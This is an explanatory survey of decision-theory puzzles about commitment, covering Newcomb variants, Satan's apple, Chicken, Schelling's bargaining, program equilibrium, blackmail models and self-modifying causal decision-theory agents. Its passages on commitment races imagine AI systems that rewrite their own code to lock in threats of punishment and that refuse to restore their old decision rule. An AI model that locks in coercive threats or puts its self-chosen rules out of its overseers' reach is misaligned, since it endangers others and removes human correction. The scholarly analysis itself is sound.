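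Everyone should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, whatever decision theory they follow, because the demon has not tried to predict their choice in this game. But their payoffs will differ. If the predictor and the demon never make mistakes, the results are as follows.

| Disposition in Newcomb's problem | Winnings in Newcomb's problem | Winnings in Newcomb's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
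| Takes both | 1,000 | 1,001,000 |

If a player will face one of these games and doesn't know which, the one-boxing disposition is worth having only if the chance of the original game is above about 50.03%. Schwarz sees no reason to think either game is more likely, so he thinks we can't say which disposition would serve us better without knowing more about the world.

A defender of one-boxing might call Newcomb's Revenge unfair. Yudkowsky holds that a problem can fairly test a decision theory only if everyone who makes the same decision gets the same payoff, however they arrived at it. In Newcomb's Revenge, two people who take both boxes can leave with very different sums. Schwarz replies that the original predictor also rewards people for a disposition. But a player in the original game can win the reward through her choice in that game, while in Newcomb's Revenge the reward depends on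 what she would do in a different game. This may explain why her poor result is weak evidence of how well she is choosing now, though she still leaves with less money.

A reader of Schwarz's post replied more practically that people often gain or lose opportunities because of how trustworthy others think they are, but rarely meet anyone like the demon. Everitt and colleagues also think that problems resembling Newcomb's are fairly common. Employers try to judge whether their employees are trustworthy, and spouses whether their partners will be faithful. As with the hitchhiker's driver, these judgements need to be only slightly better than chance to matter when the stakes are high. A gang that recruits only people who would rob a trusting employer would be a version of the Revenge, but most people have more to gain from employers than from gangs.

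The reply makes it plausible that people benefit from being trustworthy, but it gives weaker support for becoming a one-boxer. An employee who cheats may lose his reputation or his job, so CDT often recommends honesty for its effects. Neal's conditions for a Newcomb problem exclude such motives, since the player must care only about what she wins in a single game. Another comment on Schwarz's post notes that real people also care about integrity and about each other, which can give them reason to keep their word even when nobody is predicting what they will do. Someone might also be honest with employers and friends but still take both boxes if she had promised the predictor nothing.

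None of this affects a player who knows that the predictor will examine her on Thursday and that she will face the original game on Friday. On Wednesday, she can bind herself to take one box in that game without binding herself to do the same in any other.

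## Satan's apple: a series of good choices that ends badly

The hitchhiker, the woman with the toxin and the player in Newcomb's problem all gain from a commitment because someone else forms a view of what they will do or intend. Ulysses gains because his preferences are about to change. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2004) points out that a commitment can also save a perfectly rational agent from a sure loss when she faces infinitely many decisions.

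In their main example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices and offers them to Eve one at a time. She can take any finite number without penalty, but if she takes infinitely many, she must leave the Garden of Eden. Meacham adds that the first slice is half the apple, the second is half of what remains, and so on, so slice *n* is worth 1/2ⁿ to her. Leaving the Garden is worth −10 to her. Satan makes his offers faster and faster, finishing them all in two minutes.

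| Slices Eve takes | Value to her |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| The first ten | 0.999 |
| The first twenty | 0.999999 |
| Every second slice | −9.67 |
| All of them | −9 |

Eve knows the rules and wants the same things throughout. Nobody forecasts her choices, and Satan makes the same offers whatever she does.

### Why she takes every slice

Suppose Eve is considering slice eleven. If she takes only finitely many of the other slices, taking this one won't make her lose the Garden, and she gains 1/2048. If she takes infinitely many of the others, she must leave the Garden anyway, and she still gains 1/2048 by taking this one. The same argument applies to every slice, so a perfect decision-maker who treats her other choices as fixed takes every slice and ends up at −9, although she could have had 0 by refusing them all.

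Foresight doesn't help Eve. Arntzenius and colleagues contrast her with a man in Purgatory who can earn two days in Heaven by first spending a day in Hell. Each evening he gets the same offer again and accepts it, so he spends eternity in Hell. His mistake is ignoring the offers he will accept later. Eve doesn't make this mistake, because her reasoning about slice eleven covers every possible pattern of later choices.

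Afterwards, she can't point to a slice she should have refused. If she had refused any one of them, or any million, she would still have taken infinitely many and left the Garden with less apple.

This couldn't happen with a finite number of slices. If there were 1,000 and Eve had to leave only if she took them all, she would refuse the last one after taking the other 999, because she would lose 10 by taking it. With infinitely many slices, there is no last one, and no single slice determines whether she stays or leaves.

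Arntzenius and colleagues explain the general point with an outfit for a party. Suppose you have finitely many clothes, and your green trousers go better than any others with whatever else you might wear. Then the best outfit must include them, because swapping them in would improve any outfit that lacks them. But this proof assumes that there is a best outfit, which may be false if there are infinitely many outfits. So if Eve had to choose her whole set of slices at once, she would not have to take them all just because each is worth adding, and she could choose a better set. She gets into trouble when she has to decide one slice at a time.

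### No best place to stop

If Eve could bind herself at the start to stop after ten slices, she would get 0.999. Stopping after eleven would get her 1/2048 more, and stopping after twelve would be better still. The values approach 1 without reaching it, so no plan is best. Her ranking of the plans never changes. At every offer, she prefers stopping after twenty slices to stopping after ten, and prefers either to taking them all.

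Arntzenius and colleagues suggest that she pick some very large number. This advice works because the apple's value has a ceiling, so any large number gets her close to it. It would not help the agent who receives whatever whole number of dollars he names, because that amount has no ceiling. We could only rank his answers from worse to better. Rubio's *God Meets Satan's Apple* discusses a similar problem for a God who could always have created a better world.

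Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, call this pattern discontinuity at infinity. As Eve's plans include more slices, their values rise towards 1, but the plan they converge on, taking every slice, is worth −9. Bartha et al. compare this with intransitive preferences, such as preferring apple pie to blueberry, blueberry to cherry, and cherry to apple. Eve prefers one slice to none, two to one, and so on without end, but she also prefers none to all.

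Decision theorists often argue that intransitive preferences are irrational because someone who has them is open to a money pump, a series of trades that each look good to her but leave her poorer. According to Bartha and colleagues, Eve is open to one too, although her preferences have no obvious defect. They conclude that money-pump arguments are invalid unless we can solve Eve's problem, perhaps by appealing to binding or to how her expectations change as she deliberates. The player at the Allais switch lost two pennies in much the same way, so if Bartha and colleagues are right, her loss alone would not prove that her preferences were irrational.

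### How her choices might influence one another

According to Arntzenius and colleagues, whether Eve should take the first slice depends on how she expects it to affect her later choices. If taking it would lead her to take all the rest, and refusing it would lead her to refuse them, she should refuse. She should also refuse if taking it would merely raise her chance of having to leave by more than a tenth, because the whole apple is worth only 1. After ten slices, the rest of the apple is worth less than 0.001, so she should refuse the next one if taking it would raise that chance by even one in ten thousand.

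But a perfect decision-maker has no reason to expect even this much influence. At every offer, she has taken only finitely many slices, so her earlier choices don't affect what the next slice is worth. She will take it whatever she did before. She could announce that she will stop after a million, but after the millionth slice she would still have reason to take another.

A resolve to stop would also have to be extraordinarily reliable, as the philosopher Jamie Dreier pointed out to Arntzenius and colleagues. Suppose Eve's resolve left a one-in-ten-million chance of a lapse at each later offer, independently of the others. Over infinitely many offers, she would be certain to lapse infinitely often. Ulysses's ropes would still be worth having if they broke on one voyage in a thousand, but any fixed chance of a lapse at each slice, however small, would make Eve's resolve useless.

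An ordinary intention might be enough if the agent had no reason to break it. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine Fred, who must say "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions and wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he is indifferent each time. If he can make himself more likely to win by deciding at the start to say "1" every time, he would be irrational not to. Eve's decision to stop is harder to keep because at every offer she has something to gain by breaking it.

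### Blaming the rule or the lack of a rope

Arntzenius and colleagues accept that if Eve can't bind herself or influence her later choices, rationality requires her to take every slice. They blame her suffering on her inability to bind herself, which they don't consider a defect of rationality. Meacham generalises this defence as the Binding Principle, according to which a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves.

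Meacham uses "binding" here to mean having extra options, such as a button that would give Eve exactly ten slices and end the offers. Extra willpower would not help Eve if she follows standard decision theory. If she planned to refuse slice eleven and then did so, she would no longer be following the theory. She could instead make only plans that the theory allowed her to carry out, but then the result would be the same as without the extra willpower.

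Meacham shows that the principle would affect several other disputes. One is over whether EDT must be better than CDT because EDT's followers end up richer in Newcomb's problem. Causal theorists have replied with cases in which EDT's followers end up poorer. In one case, from Arntzenius, a baseball team has a 90% chance of winning each of ten games. A bet on the team wins $1 or loses $2, while a bet on its opponents wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether she will win the bet.

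If she follows EDT, she always bets on the opponents, because that bet wins her $2 rather than $1 if she is going to win, and loses her $1 rather than $2 if she is going to lose. She can expect to finish $7 down. A bettor who follows CDT ignores the predictor, backs the stronger team and can expect to finish $7 up.

But if the EDT bettor could bind herself before hearing the predictions, she would commit to backing the stronger team, so by the Binding Principle her losses don't count against EDT. This defense isn't available to CDT if Newcomb's predictor made his forecast before the player was born. The principle therefore undermines one of Arntzenius's arguments for CDT, the theory he and his co-authors accept.

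In other cases, the principle helps CDT. A man stands in the desert, an hour's walk from both Aleppo and Damascus. Death is waiting for him in one of the two cities, and is very good at predicting where people will go. Each step towards a city makes the man more confident that Death is there, so CDT tells him to turn back. Night falls in five hours, and jackals will eat him if he is still outside then, but he wastes four of those hours walking back and forth. If he could have bound himself to one city, he would have walked straight there, so under the principle, this result doesn't count against CDT either.

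Meacham rejects the principle because a decision problem with binding added is a different problem. A theory's good advice in the new problem doesn't excuse its bad advice in the original. Some causal theorists similarly point out that the man in the desert would be better off if he could choose a city at random in a way that Death couldn't predict. He would also be better off if he were omniscient, but that doesn't excuse a theory that gives bad advice to people who aren't.

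Meacham does accept the weaker principle that a bad result doesn't count against any particular decision rule if every rule has that result for agents who can't bind themselves. But this principle can't be used to defend standard decision theory in Eve's case, because some rules would let her stay in the Garden.

### Cohesive decision theory

One such rule is Meacham's "cohesive decision theory", under which an agent does what she would have bound herself to do at the outset if she had been able to. A comprehensive strategy, CS, assigns an act to every decision problem she might face. Its value is

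CoEU(CS) = Σᵢ ic(wᵢ : CS) × iu(wᵢ)

This is the expected-utility formula with a strategy in place of an act. The agent's initial degrees of belief, ic, and initial utilities, iu, replace her present ones. She follows the strategy with the highest value, even if she never planned to, which makes the theory closely related to updateless choice.

At the start, Eve values stopping after any large number of slices at almost 1, and taking them all at −9. Since no strategy is best, Meacham allows her to follow any whose value is close enough to 1, so she may stop, but his theory doesn't require her to. Stopping after twenty slices is good enough, and so is stopping after a billion, so there is always an acceptable strategy that includes the next slice. If she switched strategies at each slice, she could still take them all. Meacham notes that the theories of Bratman, Gauthier and McClennen, by contrast,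 can require an agent to stop where she planned to. To be sure of staying in the Garden, a follower of cohesive decision theory must also stick to one strategy.

Meacham admits that the theory has other problems. An alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of her local bar would do best to go and not drink, so under the theory she should go, even if she believes she will drink once she arrives. It is also unclear what should count as an agent's initial beliefs. Using the first beliefs she ever had would be arbitrary, so Meacham prefers the beliefs she ought to have if she had no evidence.

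Meacham also gives a version that uses the agent's present utilities. Eve's utilities never change, so both versions give the same result for her. But once Ulysses hears the song, he should sail on according to the original version and go to the Sirens according to the second.

### A new decision-maker at every slice

The philosopher Brian Hedden offers another way to defend Eve. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, he argues that when we judge whether someone is rational, we should treat their earlier and later selves much as we treat two different people. Hedden (2013), in *Options and Diachronic Tragedy*, applies this idea to series of choices. Eve's options at any moment are the decisions she can make at that moment. Taking every slice is never one of them, so it can't be something she ought not to have done. If she believed she would carry out whatever she decided, she would be at fault for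 not deciding to stop. Otherwise, each of her choices may be faultless even though the series is a disaster.

Arntzenius and colleagues make the case more vivid by handing Eve's decisions to infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles. Each adviser decides about one slice and cares only about Eve's interests. Adviser 37 knows he can't influence the others, so he recommends taking slice 37, and every other adviser reasons the same way.

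DiGiovanni defends Hedden's view in an online essay. He argues that an earlier self's intention doesn't oblige a later self to act, just as one person's support for a social norm doesn't oblige others to follow it. People often carry out their intentions, but he thinks this is usually because the later self has its own reasons to. Someone who has worked up the willpower to go to the gym may find it easier to exercise than to go home, and someone who promised to keep a secret may feel guilty about revealing it. Eve's decision to stop after ten slices need not give her any such reason to refuse the eleventh. DiGiovanni worries that people mistake intentions like hers for real commitments.

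DiGiovanni gives a similar answer to those who ask why the hitchhiker doesn't just pay. Suppose the hitchhiker's mother, who values his life as much as he does, finds him safe in the city with the driver, who is frail and harmless and demands that she burn $5. Nobody would ask why she doesn't just burn it. He thinks the hitchhiker's later self is in the same position.

One might object that Eve's selves all want the same thing and can see the disaster coming, unlike two prisoners who inform on each other because each wants a short sentence for himself. DiGiovanni considers a similar objection about Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. He replies that the later self would like both selves to have the million, but can't make it any more likely to be there. Similarly, refusing slice eleven won't keep Eve in the Garden if she is going to take infinitely many later slices, and if she isn't,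 she can stay without refusing it.

The objection would succeed if Eve had only finitely many selves. If finitely many people want exactly the same thing, and each has an option that is best whatever the others do, then choosing those options gives them the best possible result, because each switch to such an option improves the result. But Eve's selves have no best possible result, because whenever a plan would keep her in the Garden, one of them can improve it by taking another slice.

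But Eve's selves also reason alike, so an argument that convinces her to take slice eleven will also convince her to take slice twelve. If she could treat her decision about one slice as a decision about all the rest, she would refuse that slice. An evidential decision theorist could accept this reasoning, because each refusal would be evidence of further refusals. Ainslie's account of willpower relies on a similar link between choices, and Eve, unlike Ulysses, faces a long enough series for it to work. Arntzenius and colleagues reject this reasoning because they are causal decision theorists, so the disagreement reduces to the one about Newcomb's problem.

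Some philosophers deny that rationality depends only on what someone does at each moment. According to Andreou, Sergio Tenenbaum holds that a person can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment during it. He also thinks that some aims call for an acceptable result rather than the best one, an approach that would work well for Eve. Arntzenius and colleagues object that a rule about a whole series of choices couldn't motivate anyone, because people face only one decision at a time.

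If Eve is blameless because each of her choices was faultless, the same defence should work for much shorter series. In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) imagine Lin, who values every dollar equally and has a ticket for the St. Petersburg game. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the ticket pays $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible toss adds $1 to the ticket's expected value, so Lin values it more than any finite sum.

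A stranger is coming to tell Lin how much her ticket has won. He will then offer to exchange it for a ticket to a new game if she pays him $100. Her winnings will be finite, however large, so she will prefer the new ticket and pay. But before she knows the result, the two tickets are equally good, and paying $100 seems a waste. She therefore pays $50 to keep the stranger away, although she could have let him come and refused his offer. She would have paid for a commitment to refuse, even though her tastes never change and she faces only two choices. The guarantee that commitment is worthless, which applied to the grain trader, doesn't cover Lin because it assumes that every plan has a finite expected value.

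Russell and Isaacs point out that the time-slice defence isn't specific to infinite cases. If it excuses Lin, it also weakens the usual argument that people should maximise expected utility because otherwise they may make a series of choices that leaves them worse off. But Russell and Isaacs don't think Lin should simply resolve to keep her ticket, because she would then be using decision theory for only one special decision and ignoring it afterwards.

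### Is the power to bind oneself like a strong arm?

Arntzenius and colleagues treat the power to bind oneself as a useful extra. Someone who owns a rope can do things that others can't, but she isn't more rational for owning it. Hedden mentions the alternative view that rationality requires this power. Philosophers such as Hinchman, Bratman and Korsgaard have stressed the importance of forming intentions that guide later acts. This is plausible for ordinary people, who have limited time and attention.

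A perfect decision-maker, like Ferrero's lecturer, needs to bind herself only when she wants to stop her later self from doing what will then seem best. The definition of a perfect decision-maker doesn't include the power to bind herself, and Schwarz would say that if she uses it, she no longer decides when the time comes.

But the comparison with a strong arm is misleading in one respect. Someone too weak to lift a stone can't lift it whatever decision rule she follows, whereas Eve is able to refuse slice eleven. Another woman with the same tastes, the same offers and no way to bind herself could stop after ten slices if her rule told her to pick a stopping point and keep to it, and she would end up with 0.999 to Eve's −9. A causal theorist can correctly reply that this woman turns down a slice that would have done her no harm, but she gives up less than a thousandth of the apple.

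## The game of Chicken: what an irrevocable commitment can cost

Eve would have lost almost nothing by binding herself to stop after twenty slices. An agent can lose far more by making a commitment to influence someone who may be making one too. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other down the middle of a road. Each hopes that the other will swerve, because swerving alone is humiliating, but a crash would be much worse for both. Suppose the payoffs are as follows, with Eve's first.

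| | He swerves | He drives on |
|---|---|---|
| She swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| She drives on | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If she throws her steering wheel out of the window, she can no longer swerve. Once he sees this, he knows he will get −1 if he swerves and −10 if he doesn't, so he swerves and she wins. Collins notes in *Strategic moves and commitment* that such a move works only if the other player can observe it and the first player can't reverse it.

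Thomas Schelling made moves like this central to his theory of bargaining. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) imagines someone who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The seller won't believe him if he just says that $16,000 is his limit. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, and the seller can see that he would rather walk away. The seller can get a higher price only by finding the third party and offering him a small sum to cancel the bet. The third party may well agree, since he gets nothing if the house sells for $16,000.

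Column's commitment in McClennen's game also made Row better off. But the driver and the buyer gain at the other side's expense, which gives that side a motive to commit first.

### When both drivers throw away the wheel

Schelling also imagines a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. The first person to attach them to an offer wins, because the other can only accept or refuse. But suppose a buyer and a seller have to bargain by post, and the words bind the writer as soon as he signs. The buyer may swear to pay no more than $16,000 before he receives the letter in which the seller has sworn to accept no less than $19,000. Then there is no sale, although both would have preferred a sale at any price in between.

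The same thing can happen on the road. Suppose the driver must decide whether to throw away her steering wheel before she can see whether the other driver has thrown away his. Let q be the probability that he has. Assume that if he hasn't, he will swerve whatever she does. If she keeps her wheel and sees that he has thrown his away, she will swerve.

- Commit: (1 − q) × 1 + q × (−10) = 1 − 11q
- Stay free: (1 − q) × 0 + q × (−1) = −q

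Committing is better only if 1 − 11q is greater than −q, which means that q must be below one in ten.

| Chance that he has committed | She commits | She stays free |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| 10% | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 20% | −1.2 | −0.2 |

If a crash means a loss of C instead of 10, the limit is 1/C, or one in a thousand when C is 1,000.

Saying that a free driver always swerves is a simplification, because he would do better to drive on if he knew the other driver was about to swerve. In the symmetric equilibrium of the game without commitments, each driver drives on one time in ten, and a meeting is worth −0.1 to each. Using −0.1 instead of 0 as the value of a meeting between two free drivers raises the limit only to about 11%.

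Suppose both drivers do the calculation. If each thinks the other is unlikely to have committed, both commit and they crash. If they are alike in every respect, they must make the same estimate of the chance that the other has committed, and the only estimate that can be right for both is one in ten. Each then gets −0.1 on average. If their cars had no removable wheels, both would always swerve and get 0. Both would therefore prefer a ban on removable wheels, even though neither has made a mistake.

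Chicken tempts players to pretend to be drunk or throw away the steering wheel, which makes the game more dangerous, according to a New Statesman article on Chicken as a metaphor for the Cold War. In the James Dean film behind the metaphor, one driver goes over a cliff because his sleeve catches in the car door.

### Committing before one knows enough

So far, the drivers in Chicken have chosen whether to commit but not when. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents who can also choose when. These agents choose only by expected consequences and don't care how they came to be in their situation. They threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and they give in to threats they find credible, so each wants to commit before the other does.

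Looking before committing would be sensible if the other driver couldn't commit in the meantime. Suppose the driver thinks there is a 5% chance that he has already committed. Committing without looking is then worth 0.45 to her, as the table shows. If she took a minute to look first, she could throw away her wheel if he was still free and swerve if he wasn't, which would be worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. But if he is still free, he may commit during that minute. If the chance of this is h, looking first is worth 0.9 − 1.9h, which is less than 0.45 when h is above about 24%. She then does better to commit without looking and accept a 5% chance of a crash. If he reasons the same way, the true chance of a crash is much higher.

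Unlike the grain trader, the driver has a reason to avoid an accurate report, because once she learns that the other driver has committed, she will yield. Schelling noticed that a bargainer can have an advantage if others know that messages can't reach him, since nobody can deter him from committing. Kokotajlo adds that the race to commit depends on how much each agent has learned about the other by the time it commits, rather than on clock time.

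He worries mainly about machines that could commit themselves by altering their own programs. He imagines two that think briefly about game theory and then commit to punishing anyone who bullies them. They meet many years later, having committed to different definitions of bullying. One treats any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. That solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

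These standards can clash. Suppose that A and B have 100 units to divide and that B has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, each gets two thirds of its maximum, so A gets about 67 and B about 33. If A has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, their demands add up to about 117, and each regards the other as a bully. Both would do better under either standard than in a fight.

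Kokotajlo argues that the pressure to commit early leads agents to do so before they are clever enough to foresee this danger and make wiser commitments. Even a perfect decision-maker is exposed, because it chooses well by the beliefs it has, and early on it may not know much. When Kokotajlo first heard of updateless choice, he resolved to practise it from then on, and he is now glad that he had no way of truly committing himself. He isn't certain the problem is a big one. People seldom carry out ruinous threats, partly because they have reputations to protect, but he doubts that reputation would restrain machines as effectively.

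### The cost of losing flexibility

Strotz's reason for keeping one's options open applies to the driver too, even if nobody else commits to anything. After she throws away her wheel, a child might run into the road. Suppose a commitment brings a gain of G but, in some unforeseen case with probability r, also brings a loss of L. On average it is worth G − rL, so it is a bad commitment if L is greater than G/r. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of a child in the road, the driver shouldn't commit if hitting the child would be more than 1,000 times as bad for her as winning would be good.

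The driver can't list the unforeseen cases, but she can still estimate how often something she hadn't thought of goes wrong. If this risk were her only concern, she could reduce it by waiting until she knew more, but in a race to commit, waiting lets the other driver commit first.

She could also write exceptions into her commitment, but Schelling warns that a visible way out may make a threat less credible. If she keeps a spare wheel in case children are in the road, the other driver may hope she will use it to avoid him.

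### Commitments with conditions

Some exceptions make a commitment more useful, especially those that depend on what the other side has committed to. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of a legal contract, in which each party agrees to perform if the other does. Another example is a shop's promise to match its competitors' prices. If every shop makes this promise, none can win customers by undercutting the rest, so they can all charge the monopoly price.

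Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, formalizes conditional commitment. Each player submits a computer program to choose an act for them, and the program can read the text of the other player's program before choosing. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, trace the idea he developed to a 1988 paper by Howard.

Tennenholtz applies this to a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. In his version, two programmers each decide whether to open some of their disk space to public use. The game looks like this, with illustrative numbers and A's payoff listed first.

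| | B shares | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A refuses | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each does better by refusing, whatever the other does, so two perfect decision-makers who choose directly get 1 each. An unconditional commitment doesn't help, because if A binds herself to share, B refuses and A gets 0.

Suppose instead that A submits a program that shares if the other program is identical to it and refuses otherwise. If B submits the same program, both share and get 3. If B submits anything else, A's program refuses, and B gets at most 1. So neither player can gain by changing programs while the other's stays the same, which makes the pair a program equilibrium. Neither has to go first or trust the other, because each program shares only with a copy of itself.

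The condition is strict. Oesterheld (2018) writes in *Robust program equilibrium* that the opponent must be "an exact copy", so two programs that differ only in their spacing would refuse each other. The ability to set conditions also doesn't guarantee cooperation. If both players submit programs that always refuse, neither can gain by switching to another program, and they still get 1 each.

Making commitments conditional also doesn't settle who gets the larger share. Tennenholtz proves that a program equilibrium can produce any outcome the players could reach by choosing their acts, with or without randomizing, provided that each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could force on her. In the disk-space game that minimum is 1. A could therefore submit a program that, if B submits the same one, makes B always share and A share only half the time. A would then get 3.5 on average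 and B would get 1.5. B would accept if he were sure that A wouldn't change her program, since he would otherwise get 1. But he could propose the same arrangement with the roles reversed. If both insist on their own version, the programs don't match and both get 1.

In Chicken, a mismatch between programs can be much worse. Two drivers might each submit a program that swerves if the other program is identical and drives on otherwise. Both swerve if the programs match, but a difference of a single comma makes both drive on and crash.

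### Is there such a thing as committing first?

The players submit these programs at the same time, yet one program may still gain at the other's expense. Stuart Armstrong and his readers argued about what "first" means here after he published a model of blackmail taken from Yudkowsky. In Armstrong's *The Blackmail Equation*, a baron can reveal his affair with a countess, in which case each of them would lose 100. She can pay him 10 to keep quiet. The baron considers four tactics: revealing the affair in any case, never revealing it, revealing it only if she pays, and revealing it only if she doesn't. He works out how she would respond to each tactic if she took it as fixed. She would pay only if he chose the last one, so he adopts it and gains 10. Because she pays, he never has to carry out the threat, and the harm it would do him doesn't matter.

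In the model, the countess must treat the baron's tactic as fixed, while he chooses it by predicting her response. Armstrong, following Yudkowsky, calls the baron's position a "superior epistemic vantage" and thinks Newcomb's predictor has it too. Two agents can't each have this vantage over the other.

A reader asked why the countess couldn't already have committed herself never to pay. Another replied that whoever commits first wins, so once the baron has committed, it is too late for her to do so. A third denied that there was any "first". An agent's program already fixes what the agent will do in every situation, so the agent can only reveal that fact to others, not create it. On this view, the countess doesn't need to get in ahead of the baron. If her program refuses blackmailers and he can read it, he has nothing to gain by threatening her, whichever of them got their program earlier.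 (She might also respond to the program he started with, and ignore changes he made in order to threaten her.)

The defenders of "first" answered that an agent can have one policy at ten o'clock and another at eleven, and that someone who hears a threat before settling on a policy may have good reason to give in. By the end, the two sides were partly disagreeing about what "first" means. A program does fix what it will do, but one agent's act can still depend on another's when the other's doesn't depend on it. A driver who will go straight whatever happens is "first" in this sense, even if she got her car long after the other driver formed the habit of swerving.

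This doesn't get rid of the race, because both agents may be unyielding. If the baron threatens regardless and the countess refuses regardless, both lose 100. His threat is worth making only if the chance that she refuses is below one in eleven. Being known to refuse exposes her to a loss of 100 from any baron who threatens her anyway, but it saves her from losing 10 to every baron, so it is better for her than being known to pay if fewer than one in ten would threaten anyway. An agent may also not know everything its own program implies. It then has to decide how much to find out about others before it settles what to do, which is the problem Kokotajlo described.

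### Making collisions less costly

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that an artificial superintelligence could resist pressure from another agent by making its own commitment before simulating that agent. But two agents who both did this would be in the same position as Schelling's letter writers. The post's author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw and now claims only that the proposal might keep a slight overlap between the two sides' demands from escalating into a disaster.

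A compulsory delay might also help. Agents would announce their commitments, wait, and then confirm or withdraw them depending on what others had done. Two drivers who had both announced that they would throw away their steering wheels could then withdraw. But each would want the other to withdraw instead, so the delay could start a new race to confirm first.

Other decision theorists suggest refusing an unfair demand with some probability instead of always. Suppose B thinks that A is entitled to 50, but A demands 67. If B accepts with a probability just under three quarters, A gets slightly less than 50 on average and so gains nothing by asking for more than B thinks fair. B gets about 25 on average, whereas always refusing would leave him with nothing. But B needs some way to make himself refuse the rest of the time, because when A's demand is final, a perfect decision-maker will prefer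 the remaining 33 to nothing.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, published an agenda in April 2026 on what it calls safe Pareto improvements. These are changes to how agents conduct a conflict that leave every side at least as well off as it would otherwise have been, however the conflict turns out. Padding the cars in Chicken could leave both drivers worse off. If the padding cut the loss from a crash from 10 to 2, committing would be the better choice whenever the chance that the other driver had committed was below one half. Two drivers who adjusted to this would each commit half the time, crash in one game out of four, and average −0.5 instead of −0.1. The padding would help them only if they went on committing as rarely as before, in which case they would average −0.02.

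## A causal decision-maker that can rewrite itself

A player who expects Newcomb's predictor to examine her on Thursday can bind herself on Wednesday to take one box. A program that follows causal decision theory and can edit its own code could prepare for every such game at once by replacing its decision rule. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) conclude that the program would choose a rule that abandons causal decision theory only for some problems.

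### The cut-off date

Suppose someone switches the program on in January, and on 1 March it gains the power to edit its own code. It expects to play Newcomb's problem twice in June, once with each of two predictors, for the usual $1,000 and $1,000,000. Predictor A copied the program's code in February and will base his forecast on that copy. Predictor B will copy the code in April. Both are right 99% of the time.

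On 1 March, the program judges each possible rule by the effects of adopting it. B will read whatever the program writes today, so a rule of taking one box from B will probably cause him to put in the million. The program cannot alter the copy that A made in February, so its degree of belief that A's opaque box will be full, q, is the same for every rule it might adopt. Taking both boxes from A is therefore worth $1,000 more than taking one.

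| Rule adopted on 1 March | Expected from A | Expected from B |
|---|---|---|
| Always take one box | q × 1,000,000 | 990,000 |
| Always take both | q × 1,000,000 + 1,000 | 11,000 |
| Take one from B and both from A | q × 1,000,000 + 1,000 | 990,000 |

The third rule is the best, even though the two games may look exactly alike in June. In general, a CDT agent that can rewrite itself at time *t* will adopt the rule of always acting on whichever commitment would have had the best causal effects if made at *t*. Writers on the subject call the resulting agent "Son of CDT". Soares and Fallenstein point out that it does well in Newcomb-like problems that begin after *t* and badly in those that began before.

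The change is self-modification in the full sense. By 1 May, B has copied the code, and the old program would have wanted both of his boxes. The new one wants only one, and would turn down an offer to restore the old rule. (Making sure that the rewritten program really will behave as planned is a separate problem. Demski, in *Understanding Trust*, studies which properties of an agent survive its own modifications.)

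### Playing against a copy

The same shift occurs without a predictor. Two identical programs that use CDT play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If one program assigns probability p to the other cooperating, its expected payoff is 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting, so it defects. The other does the same, and each gets 1.

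Soares and Fallenstein suppose that the program has a chance to edit itself before anyone copies it, and that each copy has another chance afterwards. At the first chance, CDT recommends that the program edit itself to cooperate, because both copies will inherit the edit and each will get 2. If the program misses that chance, CDT recommends that each copy leave its code alone, because one copy's edit has no effect on the other.

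Unlike Ulysses, the program wants the same things at both times. Soares and Fallenstein attribute the change to its "optimization target", which combines its preferences with its way of working out what would happen if it acted differently. CDT works this out from the present moment, holding fixed whatever the agent can no longer influence. More becomes fixed as time passes, so the target changes even if the preferences don't. The program prevents further change in the target by rewriting itself.

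### Paying for a coin toss one has already lost

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009) describes a case in which the agent already knows that it has lost. Omega, the customary name for an honest and nearly perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent first hears of this when Omega, which will never come back, tells it that the coin has landed tails and asks for the money.

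Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Omega doesn't have to be very accurate for this. If it predicts correctly with probability p, paying is the better policy whenever p is above 50.5%. Had the agent known about the game, it could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 if it refused to pay.

But the agent has already seen tails, so paying would only make it $100 poorer. EDT, like CDT, recommends refusing, because the agent knows how the coin landed and paying would not be evidence of any gain. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, followers of either theory refuse Omega when they face the problem, although they would have seen the value of agreeing if asked beforehand.

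This case is harder than Newcomb's problem because people who take one box there usually leave with a million dollars, whereas no one who pays Omega here gets anything for it. *Two Types of Updatelessness* distinguishes between problems where the gain goes to the agent who makes the choice and problems like this one, where it goes to other possible selves that the agent no longer believes in.

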